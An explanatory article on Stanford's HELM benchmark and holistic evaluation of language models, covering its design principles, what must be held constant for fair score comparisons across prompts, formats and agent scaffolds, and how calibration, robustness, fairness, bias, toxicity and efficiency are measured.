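# Applying HELM's Three Principles of Holistic Evaluation to Language Models

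## What is HELM, and what are its three principles?

Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM) is a benchmark and software framework for testing language models. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) released it in November 2022. A language model is a program that takes text (the prompt) and generates more text (the completion). A benchmark is a fixed set of test items and a rule for scoring the answers, so that different people can give the same test to different models and compare the results. Benchmarks also influence research, because developers work to raise the scores that others look at.

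### Why scores were hard to compare

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced HELM, counted 405 datasets across the major publications on language models. Researchers' choices of datasets overlapped little. The papers that introduced two prominent models, Google's T5 and Anthropic's Anthropic-LM, had no dataset in common. Liang and colleagues could find no public results for several other models, including Yandex's YaLM.

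Even a shared dataset did not guarantee a fair comparison. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense inference, some researchers had reported accuracy after fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task), while others had reported accuracy from prompting alone. The two figures had the same name but came from different experiments. Liang and colleagues did not blame anyone for this, because prompting with examples was not yet common practice when T5 appeared.

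To measure the gap, the Stanford team checked earlier results against the 16 core use cases in its own benchmark. On average, a model had results for 17.9% of them, or just under three. That count was generous because it included any result from any later paper, under any conditions. HELM raised the figure to 96.0%, with every model tested under the same conditions. Technical faults account for the remaining 4%; some models, for instance, did not return the probabilities that certain tests need. The 17.9% measures how far earlier work covered the use cases that the team considered important, so a different list would have given a different number.

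The problem has continued with models released since 2022. *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (Mai and Liang, 2024) discusses Google's published comparison of Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Google reported 90.04% for Gemini Ultra using an elaborate prompting method, but compared it with a GPT-4 score from ordinary prompting. When both models were given ordinary prompting, their order reversed, with Gemini Ultra at 83.7% and GPT-4 at the 86.4% that OpenAI had reported. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites a wider gap for a single model, LLaMA 65B, which has published MMLU scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 because the testers used different evaluation software.

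Coverage is also still patchy. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, gathered public scores for 188 models on 316 benchmarks and could fill only 7.6% of the table. After they dropped the models and benchmarks with the fewest results, the share rose to 23.3%. Neither number is directly comparable with the 17.9%, since the list of benchmarks is far longer, but both reflect the same habit of developers choosing their own tests. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), developers tend to publish the ones that show their model at its best.

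### From a use case to a number

HELM divides an evaluation into parts, and the rest of its design depends on that division. Liang and colleagues use a question from the anatomy section of MMLU to explain the parts.

A *scenario* is a use case that the evaluator wants to test. The evaluator defines it by task, domain and language and represents it with a set of test items, without yet involving a model. In the example, the task is question answering, the domain is anatomy and the language is English. Each item has an input and one or more reference answers. Here the input is a question about which term describes "the body's ability to maintain its normal state". The references are anabolism, catabolism, tolerance and homeostasis, with homeostasis tagged as correct.

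*Adaptation* is the procedure that gets a general language model to answer the test items. A language model continues text, and a bare exam question has many plausible continuations. HELM narrows them down with few-shot prompting, which places a few solved examples before the real question. The anatomy prompt opens with a line announcing multiple-choice questions about anatomy. Solved questions follow, each ending with the correct letter; the one shown in the paper is about the pleura, the membrane around the lungs. The test question comes next, with four options lettered A to D, of which D is correct, and the prompt ends with "Answer:". The evaluator sets the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero and limits the completion to one token (a word or a piece of a word), so the model has room for only a single letter.

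Each prompt normally includes five solved examples, which stay the same for every item in a scenario. Because the choice of examples can change the score, the team repeated each experiment three times with different ones. The evaluator can also pose the same question by attaching each answer to it in a separate prompt and checking which answer the model assigns the highest probability. Both methods are reasonable, but they can produce very different scores.

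A *metric* is a formula that turns the model's outputs into a number for one quality. Liang and colleagues illustrate the format with sample numbers for the anatomy scenario. Exact match, the share of items with the right letter, is 0.571. It drops to 0.551 when the items contain small disturbances such as typos, and to 0.524 when the changes concern dialect or the social group that a text mentions. The calibration error, which measures how far the model's stated probabilities are from how often it is right, is 0.221. The sample also includes a figure for running time, but none for bias or toxicity, because a single-letter answer has no text in which either could appear. HELM's 2022 benchmark did not include anatomy. It used five of the 57 MMLU subjects, and *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) lists them as abstract algebra, chemistry, computer security, econometrics and US foreign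 policy.

In a *run*, an evaluator tests one model on one scenario with one adaptation, then computes the metrics. Because these parts are separate, the evaluator can change the prompt without changing the questions, or add a metric without changing anything else.

### The three principles

Liang and colleagues hold that a holistic evaluation has three elements. The first is "broad coverage and recognition of incompleteness". The same language model can summarise a news story, answer a science question and sort customer complaints, so testing one use reveals little about the others. But nobody can test every use. Liang and colleagues therefore begin with a *taxonomy*, a structured list of everything they would like to test, and openly select what to test from it. Anything in the taxonomy but not in the benchmark is then a known gap. Earlier collections such as SuperGLUE and BIG-bench started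 from datasets, and a list of datasets doesn't show what is missing.

The team built the taxonomy from existing sources. For tasks, they used the subject tracks of ACL 2022, a major conference on language processing. They divided domains by the kind of text, who wrote it or appears in it, and when it dates from. The taxonomy has a place for detecting toxic language in Arabic tweets from Egypt, although the 2022 benchmark tested only English. For qualities, the team collected the topics of AI conferences and kept those that an outsider can measure from a model's inputs and outputs. They acknowledge that this method is limited because conferences reflect what researchers study. For example, companies were already selling language models as tools for writing advertising copy, but that use had no track of its own.

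"Multi-metric measurement" is based on the view that a socially useful system has to satisfy several values at once. Most benchmarks reported accuracy and left other qualities to separate, specialized datasets. One test might show that a model was accurate and another that it sometimes produced toxic text, but a researcher couldn't tell whether the two occurred together in any realistic use. HELM applies seven categories of metric (accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency) to the same scenarios, so researchers can see the trade-offs among them.

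Strictly applied, the principle requires measuring every quality on every scenario. The 2022 benchmark covered 98 of the 112 possible quality-scenario pairs, or 87.5%. Eight of the missing pairs come from four multiple-choice scenarios, which have no scores for bias or toxicity. The other six come from two summarisation scenarios, which have no scores for calibration, robustness or fairness. Most of the missing measurements had no sensible definition. The authors doubted that the rest would be valid, for example because altering a long text might change what a good summary of it should contain.

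HELM calls for standardization because it evaluates the language model itself, not a system built around it for one task. If a developer polishes the prompt for one model but not for another, the difference between their scores reflects both the models and the prompts. The evaluator should therefore control how each model is adapted and, as far as possible, test all models on the same scenarios. Liang and colleagues chose simple, generic prompts. They knew that more sophisticated ones would produce higher scores, but they wanted to encourage models that respond well to ordinary language.

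Testing every model under the same conditions can put some at a disadvantage. The developers of T0++ designed it for prompts without examples, but HELM gave it five examples, like the other models. The authors concede that one can call this unfair. They recommend that developers state publicly how others should evaluate their models, which would at least make any disagreement about the method explicit.

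### One score, a list of scores, a matrix

HELM's principles change the form of a benchmark's results. ImageNet, the benchmark that shaped modern computer vision, gives each model a single accuracy. GLUE, a collection of language tasks, gives each model an accuracy for each task and an average. HELM gives each model a *score matrix*, with scenarios along one side and metrics along the other.

A result from 2022 shows why HELM measures more than accuracy. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about books and film scripts, the model TNLG v2 from Microsoft and NVIDIA had the third-highest accuracy, at 72.6%. Small changes to the text lowered its score to 38.9%, a weakness that the accuracy ranking alone would not have shown.

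The drawback of the matrix is that, unlike a single score, it does not rank the models. One model is clearly better than another only if it leads in every cell, which almost never happens. Someone therefore has to decide which cells matter. A company that wants to run a model on mobile phones, for example, will give more weight to efficiency than a company with a data centre. Liang and colleagues think the matrix represents this choice accurately, though they admit that so many numbers may overwhelm users.

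### The 2022 release

The first version of HELM covered 30 models from 12 organisations. Anyone could download ten of them, 17 were available through a restricted interface, and three were closed to the public but their owners gave the team access. Of the 42 scenarios, 16 were core scenarios, on which the team used the full range of metrics. The other 26 were targeted scenarios, which isolate a particular skill or risk, such as reasoning, disinformation or the reproduction of copyrighted text. The evaluation involved 4,939 runs and about 17 million queries. The team spent $38,001 on commercial models and used about 19,500 GPU hours on the open ones. It also published every prompt and completion so that readers could check the individual answers behind a score.

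HELM's 2022 ranking is no use to anyone choosing a model today, but its design and what the team learned about measurement are less dated. In that ranking, which predates ChatGPT, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was the most accurate model and won more than 90% of its head-to-head comparisons. In the launch post, *Language Models are Changing AI*, Bommasani, Liang and Lee called the findings a "current snapshot" and noted that Meta had released a new model the day before. Zeng and Papailiopoulos began collecting scores for their 2026 table with models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

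### Software, leaderboards and method

The name HELM refers to several things, including an open-source Python framework. The framework's components follow the paper's vocabulary. Stanford CRFM's *Code Structure* lists Scenario, Adapter and Metric among the main classes, and a RunSpec specifies each run. Anyone can install the package and add their own tests.

HELM is also the name of the leaderboards, the public tables of results that CRFM produced with this software. The 2022 benchmark, now called HELM Classic, is one of them. Later leaderboards, such as HELM Lite, have different scenarios and fewer metrics, so a "HELM score" is hard to interpret without knowing which leaderboard it comes from. Under Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, in effect since 1 June 2026, the code and leaderboards remain available, but CRFM adds no new results.

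Holistic evaluation as a method is separate from both. Stanford HAI's *Holistic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Medical Applications* presents MedHELM, which applies the framework to medical tasks, and other teams have applied it to images and audio. But using the software does not make an evaluation holistic. The opening example in Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, the front page of the documentation, tests one old model, GPT-2, on at most ten philosophy questions. This is a correct use of the package, but it satisfies none of the three principles. A hospital or a ministry could follow all three using its own test items and code other than HELM's.

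## What must be held constant for two models' scores to be comparable?

A benchmark score depends on the model and on how the evaluator obtained it. To compare two models, the evaluator has to hold at least eight things constant: the test items, prompt template, solved examples, answer format, decoding settings, method of extracting answers from the output, scoring code and version of each model. A mismatch in any one of them can change the scores by more than the difference between the models.

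### What to fix, and why

Running a model on a full dataset is expensive, so evaluators usually test on a sample. HELM's 2022 benchmark used at most 1,000 items per scenario. If a model answers about 75% of such a sample correctly, random sampling can move its score by almost three points in either direction. Giving both models the same items makes the comparison more precise, because an unusually hard sample lowers both scores.

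The order of the answer options matters too. Manik and Wang (2026) compared seven open models in *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*. They found that the correct answer came first in all 500 items of their prepared copy of TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test about common misconceptions. A model that always chose option A would have scored 100%. After they shuffled the options, it would have scored 23.8%.

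The prompt template is the fixed text around each question, such as the instructions and the word "Answer:". Liang and colleagues tried several variants on NaturalQuestions, where the model answers a search query from a passage. With one variant, Anthropic-LM reached 67.3%, but BLOOM, an open model from the BigScience project, fell from about 60% to 8.5%.

When HELM drew its five solved examples at random three times, the best and worst draws typically scored less than three points apart for 24 of the 28 models in this part of the analysis. NaturalQuestions was again an exception, with a typical gap of 17 points. OpenAI's davinci scored 0.376, 0.611 and 0.636 on its three draws there, measured by word overlap with the reference answer, so a team that ran only the first draw would have thought it a much weaker model. Going from no examples to one helped every model on nearly every scenario,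 but further examples brought no consistent benefit.

Decoding settings control how the model picks each token and when it stops. In 2022, HELM used a temperature of zero and a five-token limit for TruthfulQA answers, and a temperature of 0.3 and a 128-token limit for news summaries. Five tokens are enough for an option letter but not for written reasoning.

When a model writes more than a single letter, a program has to find the answer in the text. Manik and Wang traced some of the apparent failures of Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning on mathematics to outputs from which their program couldn't extract a final answer. They count this as a real weakness because software that depends on the model would have the same trouble. But it is a different weakness from being bad at mathematics, and a single accuracy figure combines the two.

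Scoring code can change after the models have finished running. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) examined τ²-bench, a simulated customer-service test whose maintainers had corrected and announced a grading error. Gemini 3 Flash moved from ninth place to a tie for fifth after the correction, although no model was run again.

The model itself can also change. Liang and colleagues recorded when they queried each commercial model, but they had to assume that it stayed the same during the evaluation. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) later found in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that some providers replace a model's weights without notice and keep the same name. Services that resell access to many models may also supply versions with different numerical precision under one name.

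### When the best format differs by model

Changing the answer format caused some of the largest changes in score in HELM's prompting analysis. In HellaSwag, a model has to choose the most plausible ending to an unfinished passage. When Liang and colleagues put each ending in a separate prompt and counted the most probable one as the answer, OPT (175B), an open model from Meta, scored 79.1%, among the best results. When they showed it all the endings together, labeled with letters as in an exam, it scored 30.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. With a third method, which corrects for how probable each ending is on its own, it scored 54.8%.

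The comparison between 79.1% and 30.2% is imperfect because the exam-style prompt included five solved examples and the separate prompts had none. But examples usually raised accuracy in HELM's tests, so they are unlikely to explain the 49-point drop.

All six models in this experiment did best on HellaSwag with separate prompts. An evaluator could choose that format and treat every model well. OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, offers no such solution:

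| Format on OpenBookQA | OPT (175B) | Anthropic-LM |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompts, with correction | 58.6% | 55.8% |
| Separate prompts | 44.6% | 44.4% |
| All options together | 30.9% | 69.6% |

OPT leads Anthropic-LM by about 3 points in the top row and trails it by 39 in the bottom row. If each model uses its own best format, Anthropic-LM leads by 11. Anthropic-LM's best format was the worst for the other five models.

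The phrase "the same conditions" is ambiguous, because every row of the table satisfies it. It can mean that every model receives the same text, or that every model receives a format that suits it equally well. No format satisfies both meanings on OpenBookQA. Liang and colleagues prioritized giving every model the same text, and acknowledged that their results raise "fundamental questions" about whether uniform treatment is fair.

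### Five prompting methods on seven benchmarks

Prompt choice has continued to affect rankings since 2022. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) tested six later models on seven HELM benchmarks, three general and four medical, with five prompting methods.

The baseline was HELM's common zero-shot prompt, which contains no solved examples and does not ask for reasoning. The second method put the same instruction into the format of DSPy, a framework that builds prompts from interchangeable parts. The third added a request for step-by-step reasoning (chain-of-thought prompting). The last two kept this request and searched automatically for a better prompt. BFRS tries random sets of up to three solved examples and keeps the set that scores highest on validation data. MIPROv2 also has a language model propose new instructions, and searches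 over combinations of instructions and examples.

The table gives accuracy averaged over the seven benchmarks.

| Model | HELM baseline | Step-by-step reasoning | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 Mini | 70.9% | 72.7% | 73.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8% | 69.4% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4% | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 61.0% | 65.7% | 65.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2% | 64.0% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8% | 59.0% | 60.4% |

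Models gained an average of 6 percentage points over the baseline when each used its best prompt. The gains ranged from 2.3 points for o3 Mini to 12.6 for the small Qwen3 4B, and these differences changed the models' ranking on five of the seven benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 77.1% to 76.3% under HELM's prompt, but Claude led by 80.6% to 78.4% when each model used its best prompt.

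Each score in this reversal has a margin of error of two to three points, so neither lead is secure. Results on other benchmarks are firmer. On MedCalc-Bench, which asks for medical calculations from patient notes, o3 Mini's 13-point lead over Claude (34.0% to 21.0%) became a near tie (34.7% to 35.3%). On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4o went from 3 points behind Gemini 2.0 Flash to more than 6 points ahead.

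The headline gain may also be inflated. It compares the baseline with whichever method did best for each model. Although BFRS and MIPROv2 never used the test set in their searches, Aali and colleagues used test scores to identify the best method. The highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, even if all the methods are equally good.

Their own figures put the inflation from choosing prompts on the test set at less than half a point of the average gain. If an evaluator had decided beforehand to use step-by-step reasoning for every model, the average gain would have been 5.7 points instead of 6.1, and the models' order would still have changed on the same five benchmarks. Claude's lead over o3 Mini on MMLU-Pro would have been larger, at 79.7% to 76.2%, because o3 Mini did best there with a plain prompt.

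The study provides less evidence about the effect of exact wording than its headline suggests. Putting HELM's instruction into DSPy's format raised the average only from 60.5% to 61.4%. Asking for reasoning raised it to 66.2%, and the automatic searches added almost nothing. On MedCalc-Bench, reasoning also made scores less sensitive to the rest of the prompt. Qwen3 4B averaged 8.7% across prompts without reasoning (standard deviation 3.5 points) and 21.7% across prompts with it (standard deviation 1.0 points). The baseline had mainly lowered the scores of models that do not reason unless asked, which would explain why o3 Mini, the only reasoning model of the six, gained least.

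Aali and colleagues ran each configuration once, mostly on multiple-choice and short-answer tasks. Their results may not carry over to long free-text answers.

### An ordinary prompt, the best prompt or a range

Evaluators who disagree about prompts are often trying to measure different quantities. One is how well a model does with an ordinary prompt that nobody has tuned for it. Liang and colleagues wanted to measure this, so they kept their prompts generic. Measuring it takes few resources, and evaluators don't have to decide how long to search for a better prompt. However, they still have to pick the ordinary prompt, and their choice may happen to suit one model.

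The other quantity is how well a model does with the best prompt anyone can find for it. A company that builds a product around one model will tune its prompts, so this score is closer to what the company can expect. It is also the relevant score for judging whether a model can do a task at all. However, which prompt counts as "best" depends on how hard someone has looked. A fair comparison would need the same search effort for each model, but developers know their own models better than an outside evaluator does.

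Searching for a better prompt can also lower a model's score. With only 35 training and 35 validation questions, MIPROv2 lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score on MMLU-Pro from 64.7% to 56.5%. A tuned prompt may also cost more to use. Aali and colleagues spent less than $10 per search, but the resulting prompts added around 1,800 tokens to every question, compared with 164 for a simple request to reason.

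Aali and colleagues recommend that leaderboards show results for several prompts, which would make readers more careful than a single ranking does. On MMLU-Pro, Claude beats o3 Mini under only three of their five prompting methods. Manik and Wang also ran every model with three prompt styles on four test sets, for 84 combinations. Their two strongest entries used different styles. Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B scored highest, at 0.776, without examples, and the smaller Gemma-4-E4B scored 0.758 with worked examples.

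Testing a range of prompts multiplies the number of runs an evaluation needs, and it covers only the prompts that someone thought to include. Developers can also game the evaluation by adding prompts until their model wins. Aali and colleagues suggest using standard families of prompts and disclosing how much searching went into each result. The most defensible arrangement is for the evaluator to run every model on the same small set of prompts, chosen before anyone sees the results. One of them can serve as the ordinary prompt, and the highest score gives a rough idea of what tuning the prompt could achieve.

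### Models that reason before answering

Many recent models generate long reasoning before they answer, even if the prompt does not ask for it, and only some let the user turn this "thinking" off. An evaluator who sends every model the same prompt may therefore be comparing a model that answers immediately with one that first writes thousands of tokens.

In *HELM Arabic*, Mai, Taleb and Elhagry switched off optional thinking and excluded models whose thinking they could not switch off. They tested models on seven Arabic benchmarks without solved examples, using Arabic letters for the answer options and at most 1,000 random items from each subset. A bug in the first version left out passages that some questions depended on, and the corrected version has slightly different scores.

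The rule prevented models from gaining accuracy through extra computation before answering, so differences in thinking budgets could not affect the ranking. This makes the comparison useful for someone who needs fast, cheap answers in Arabic.

But the Arabic leaderboard does not show how the same models would do with thinking switched on, and the excluded models have no score at all. The order could also change, since asking for reasoning helped the six models in the DSPy study unevenly. LLM-X, a model from Arabic.AI, which collaborated on the leaderboard, came first. That makes it the best of the models that answered without thinking, but not necessarily the best model for Arabic. HELM did not apply the rule against thinking everywhere, since Aali and colleagues cite a thinking version of Qwen3 among the entries on another HELM leaderboard.

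Evaluators can instead allow thinking and fix its budget, but companies define their settings differently. *TAU-bench Airline*, a results page of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), defines "high" effort as 4,096 reasoning tokens for models from companies other than OpenAI. OpenAI doesn't disclose the budgets behind its settings, so two models at "high" may receive very different amounts of computation. Kapoor and colleagues also found that a higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons, though a larger budget might have changed that. HAL lists a model's different effort levels as separate entries with their costs, so readers can choose the comparison they need. They can't do this when the evaluator has turned thinking off for every model.

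### Agents and the software around them

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, for example by browsing websites, running code or changing a flight booking. The set of prompts, tools and control software that lets it do so is called a *scaffold*. To compare agents, an evaluator has to fix the eight settings for ordinary models as well as the scaffold, the limits on steps and spending, and the state of the websites or files the agents work with.

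Kapoor and colleagues, a Princeton-led team that included several of HELM's authors, built HAL for this purpose. They chose nine models and nine benchmarks in web navigation, programming, science and customer service. Before HAL, only two of these benchmarks had results for four or more of the models with the same scaffold. HAL's shared software, or harness, accepts any agent that can take a task and return a response. It runs the agents in parallel on hundreds of virtual machines, logs each call to the model and adds up the cost.

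The team spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts at tasks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) estimates that later additions brought the total to about $46,000 for 242 full runs. The average cost per run ranged from $13 on the cheapest benchmark to more than $450 on Online Mind2Web, which tests tasks on live websites. Cost also limited how far the team could standardize. They expected to pay about $20,000 to test Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web, so they tested Claude Sonnet 4 there instead.

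Scaffolds had a large effect on both cost and accuracy. On Online Mind2Web, GPT-5 with the SeeAct scaffold cost $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 with Browser-Use cost $1,577, yet their accuracy differed by only two points. Claude models did better with Browser-Use and OpenAI's models with SeeAct, so using one scaffold for all models would have favoured one company. Cheaper options at least matched the most expensive model's accuracy on eight of the nine benchmarks.

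A later result cast doubt on using a shared scaffold. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data, and HAL had tested all models on it with a scaffold called CORE-Agent. In December 2025, the HAL team's *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reported the results of switching to Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. The figure for Opus 4.1 with Claude Code comes from *Claude Code*, another HAL results page.

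| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |

The older Opus 4.1 beats Opus 4.5 by 9 points with the CORE-Agent scaffold but loses by 36 with Claude Code. The HAL team then checked the failures by hand and raised Opus 4.5's score to 95%, because the automatic grader had rejected valid answers on eight tasks and a ninth task had become impossible when a dataset went offline. The team could not say why the scaffold mattered so much. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may hold back stronger models. The team had designed HAL assuming that one scaffold would work for all models, but now thought this might no longer be true.

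Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how much this matters for rankings. They analysed 22 benchmarks, nine from HAL and 13 from another collection, the Harbor Index. Their measure of reliability runs from 0 to 1 and gives the share of variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between models. With T tasks and S scaffolds, it is:

reliability = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × task)/T + V(model × scaffold)/S + V(rest)/(T × S)]

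V(model) is the variance due to lasting differences between models. V(model × task) and V(model × scaffold) measure how much particular models suit particular tasks or scaffolds, and V(rest) is the remaining variance. Adding tasks shrinks every term that contains T but leaves V(model × scaffold)/S unchanged. HAL has only two or three scaffolds for each benchmark, so this term stays large. Even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise reliability by at most 0.097.

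When Hardy and colleagues treated each combination of model and scaffold as one product, the benchmarks ranked the products with a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99. For the underlying models, reliability ranged from 0.15 to 0.84. A company choosing between finished agents can therefore trust such a leaderboard much more than a researcher who wants to know which model is better can.

Standardized software can also contain errors that affect some agents more than others. Liu's audit of HAL's published records found that in TAU-bench Airline, a customer-service benchmark, HAL's general-purpose scaffold trailed a scaffold written for the benchmark by 13 points on tasks that involved the flight database. The grader caused this gap because it ran only if a conversation ended in a certain way. It had graded 98% of the specialized scaffold's attempts but only 51% of the general one's, and the records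 counted the rest as failures. Once Liu graded every attempt, the overall gap disappeared, although the general scaffold still trailed slightly for most individual models.

Liu also found that HAL had counted some costs twice. The error affected 44 of the 94 leaderboard rows that he could check, which makes moderate differences in cost hard to interpret. For example, *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists that model's cost on CORE-Bench as $169 with CORE-Agent and $87 with Claude Code. Double counting alone could produce a gap of that size, but not the ninefold gap on Online Mind2Web. The HAL team reproduced Liu's findings within five weeks and added warnings to the site, but as of early November 2026 the published numbers were unchanged.

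According to Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL), the team has since paused adding new models and now focuses on reliability, including whether agents behave consistently and safely. The follow-up study, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), uses the same harness and covers 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

Other leaderboards now rank each model together with its setup. Each row of Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering*, a 2026 coding leaderboard, lists the model, the scaffold, the effort level and a version number. GPT-6 Astra appears twice near the top, both times with OpenAI's Codex scaffold. It costs $3.87 per checkpoint (a stage of a coding task) at the highest effort level and $1.33 at medium effort. But the two rows also have different version numbers, so effort may not be the only reason for the difference in cost.

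## What should be measured besides accuracy, and how?

Liang and colleagues drew HELM's metrics from 32 desirable qualities they found in AI conference topics, including accuracy, privacy, creativity and emotional intelligence. They dropped every quality that required more than *black-box access*, which means sending text to a model and reading its output. They excluded privacy and training cost because these depend on how the developer built the model. Security depends on the larger system around the model, and accountability and user experience depend on the social setting.

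Seven qualities remained: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and response speed. The team then restored training energy and carbon emissions, because some developers publish enough to estimate them, and grouped both with speed under "efficiency". The seven categories therefore cover what outsiders could measure in 2022, which is not necessarily what matters most. For example, a hospital may well care more about privacy than about how a model handles typos.

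HELM measures accuracy differently depending on the scenario. For multiple-choice questions, accuracy is the share of exact matches. For most open questions, it is the word overlap with a reference answer, and for summaries it is the overlap of two-word sequences (ROUGE-2). Each score is an average over test items, so a model can serve a small group of users badly and still score high.

### Calibration and selective classification

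A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. If it labels 1,000 sentences as toxic, each with a probability of 0.7, about 700 of them should be toxic. HELM takes the probability that the model assigns to its own answer, sorts the answers by that probability and divides them into ten bins of equal size. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy:

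ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |conf_b − acc_b|

Here n is the number of answers, n_b is the number in bin b, conf_b is the mean confidence in that bin, and acc_b is the share of its answers that are right.

Suppose a model gives ten answers and the evaluator uses two bins of five. In the first bin, the mean confidence is 0.6 and two of the five answers are right, so the gap is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. In the second bin, the mean confidence is 0.9 and four answers are right, so the gap is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. Each bin holds half of the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15. A perfectly calibrated model would score zero.

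A low ECE does not guarantee that a model's confidence is useful. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can reach an ECE of zero by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy. The model in the example is right six times out of ten. If it gave every answer a confidence of 0.6, its ECE would fall from 0.15 to zero, but users could no longer use its confidence to tell the half of its answers that is 80% right from the half that is 40% right.

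*Selective classification* measures this ability to separate good answers from bad ones. The evaluator lets the model abstain on the items where it is least confident and computes its accuracy on the rest. HELM reports accuracy on the 10% of answers with the highest confidence, and average accuracy over all possible cut-offs. A bank that passes its chatbot's doubtful answers to a human would learn more from these numbers than from the ECE. According to Liang and colleagues, many models assign lower confidence to harder items even when their raw probabilities are wrong.

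### Robustness and fairness

To measure robustness, HELM changes each test item in ways that should not affect the answer. The standard recipe puts the text in lowercase, contracts phrases such as "it is", tries to misspell each word with a probability of 0.1, and replaces each space with one to three spaces. The score is the worst-case accuracy:

Robustness = (1/n) × Σ_i min_j m(model(T_j(x_i)), y_i)

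In this formula, x_i is a test item, y_i is its reference answer, T_j(x_i) is one version of the item, and m is the accuracy score for a single answer. The model's score on an item is its lowest score on any version. The original counts as one of the versions, so robustness can never exceed accuracy.

Some changes to a question should change the answer. For two scenarios, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and IMDB (film reviews to classify as positive or negative), HELM uses existing *contrast sets*, which are items that researchers edited by hand to flip the correct answer. These edits are much harder for models. GLM, a model from Tsinghua University, lost 1.7 points on film reviews under the automatic changes and almost nine under the manual ones. GPT-J, a small open model, had 55% accuracy on BoolQ but a worst-case score of 3.6%. A model that answers "yes" to nearly everything would produce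 this pattern, because it can be right about half the time but can't get both versions of a question right.

HELM measures fairness with the same worst-case formula but changes the inputs in different ways. It replaces words of Standard American English with African American English equivalents, swaps gendered words such as "grandfather" and "grandmother", and replaces names common in one racial group with names common in another. It changes the reference answers to match.

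When a dataset records which groups wrote a text or appear in it, HELM also compares accuracy between the groups directly. In CivilComments, models detect toxic comments from news sites. Anthropic-LM correctly classified 62.8% of the comments that mention Christians and 54.7% of those that mention Muslims. Few datasets contain such records, so most of HELM's fairness scores come from the automatic changes.

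### Bias, toxicity and efficiency

Fairness in HELM concerns how accurate a model is for different groups. Bias concerns which groups appear in the text that it writes. The evaluator counts words from fixed lists (such as "she" and "niece", or "he" and "nephew") across all completions, then calculates how far the shares are from equal:

Representation bias = ½ × Σ_i |p_i − 1/k|

Here k is the number of groups and p_i is group i's share of the counted words. If the completions contain five male words and two female ones, the bias is ½ × (|5/7 − ½| + |2/7 − ½|) = 0.214. The maximum is 0.5 for two genders and 0.667 for HELM's three racial groups. To measure stereotypes, HELM repeats the count only in completions that contain a given term, such as "mathematician", and averages the result over a list of terms.

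Toxicity is the share of completions that score 0.5 or higher on Perspective API. This free service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, takes a short text and returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1.

To measure training efficiency, HELM estimates the energy used by multiplying the number of processors by their power draw, the training time and a factor of 1.1 for data-centre overhead. It then multiplies that energy by the carbon intensity of the local electricity to estimate emissions. By these rough estimates, BLOOM took more energy to train than OPT (474 megawatt-hours against 346) but caused about a quarter of the emissions (30 tonnes of CO2 against 127), because its developers trained it in France, where electricity is low in carbon.

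The time a model needs to answer has two parts:

Time = F(prompt tokens) + g × output tokens

F gives the time to process a prompt of a given length, and g is the time to generate each token. HELM estimates the total in two ways. The first uses the provider's own hardware with random delays removed, which approximates the best case for a customer. The second assumes the same Nvidia hardware and software for every model, so that differences come from the models themselves. The second estimate requires knowing a model's architecture, so the team could compute it only for models whose developers had published it.

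### The 14 empty cells

HELM filled 98 of the 112 cells in its score matrix. The 14 missing scores are bias and toxicity for HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, TruthfulQA and MMLU, and calibration, robustness and fairness for the news summarisation scenarios CNN/DailyMail and XSUM.

A cell counts as filled if HELM computes any of the measures in its category, so some of the 98 filled cells are measured more thoroughly than others. Robustness is filled for 14 scenarios, for example, but only two of them have contrast sets. GLM's performance dropped more on the contrast sets than with changes to typos and spacing, so a robustness score based only on those changes may be too high.

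### Are correlated metrics redundant?

In the 2022 results, accuracy, robustness and fairness were strongly correlated across all scenarios. If the more accurate model is nearly always also more robust and fairer, the altered test items seem to add queries and costs but no information.

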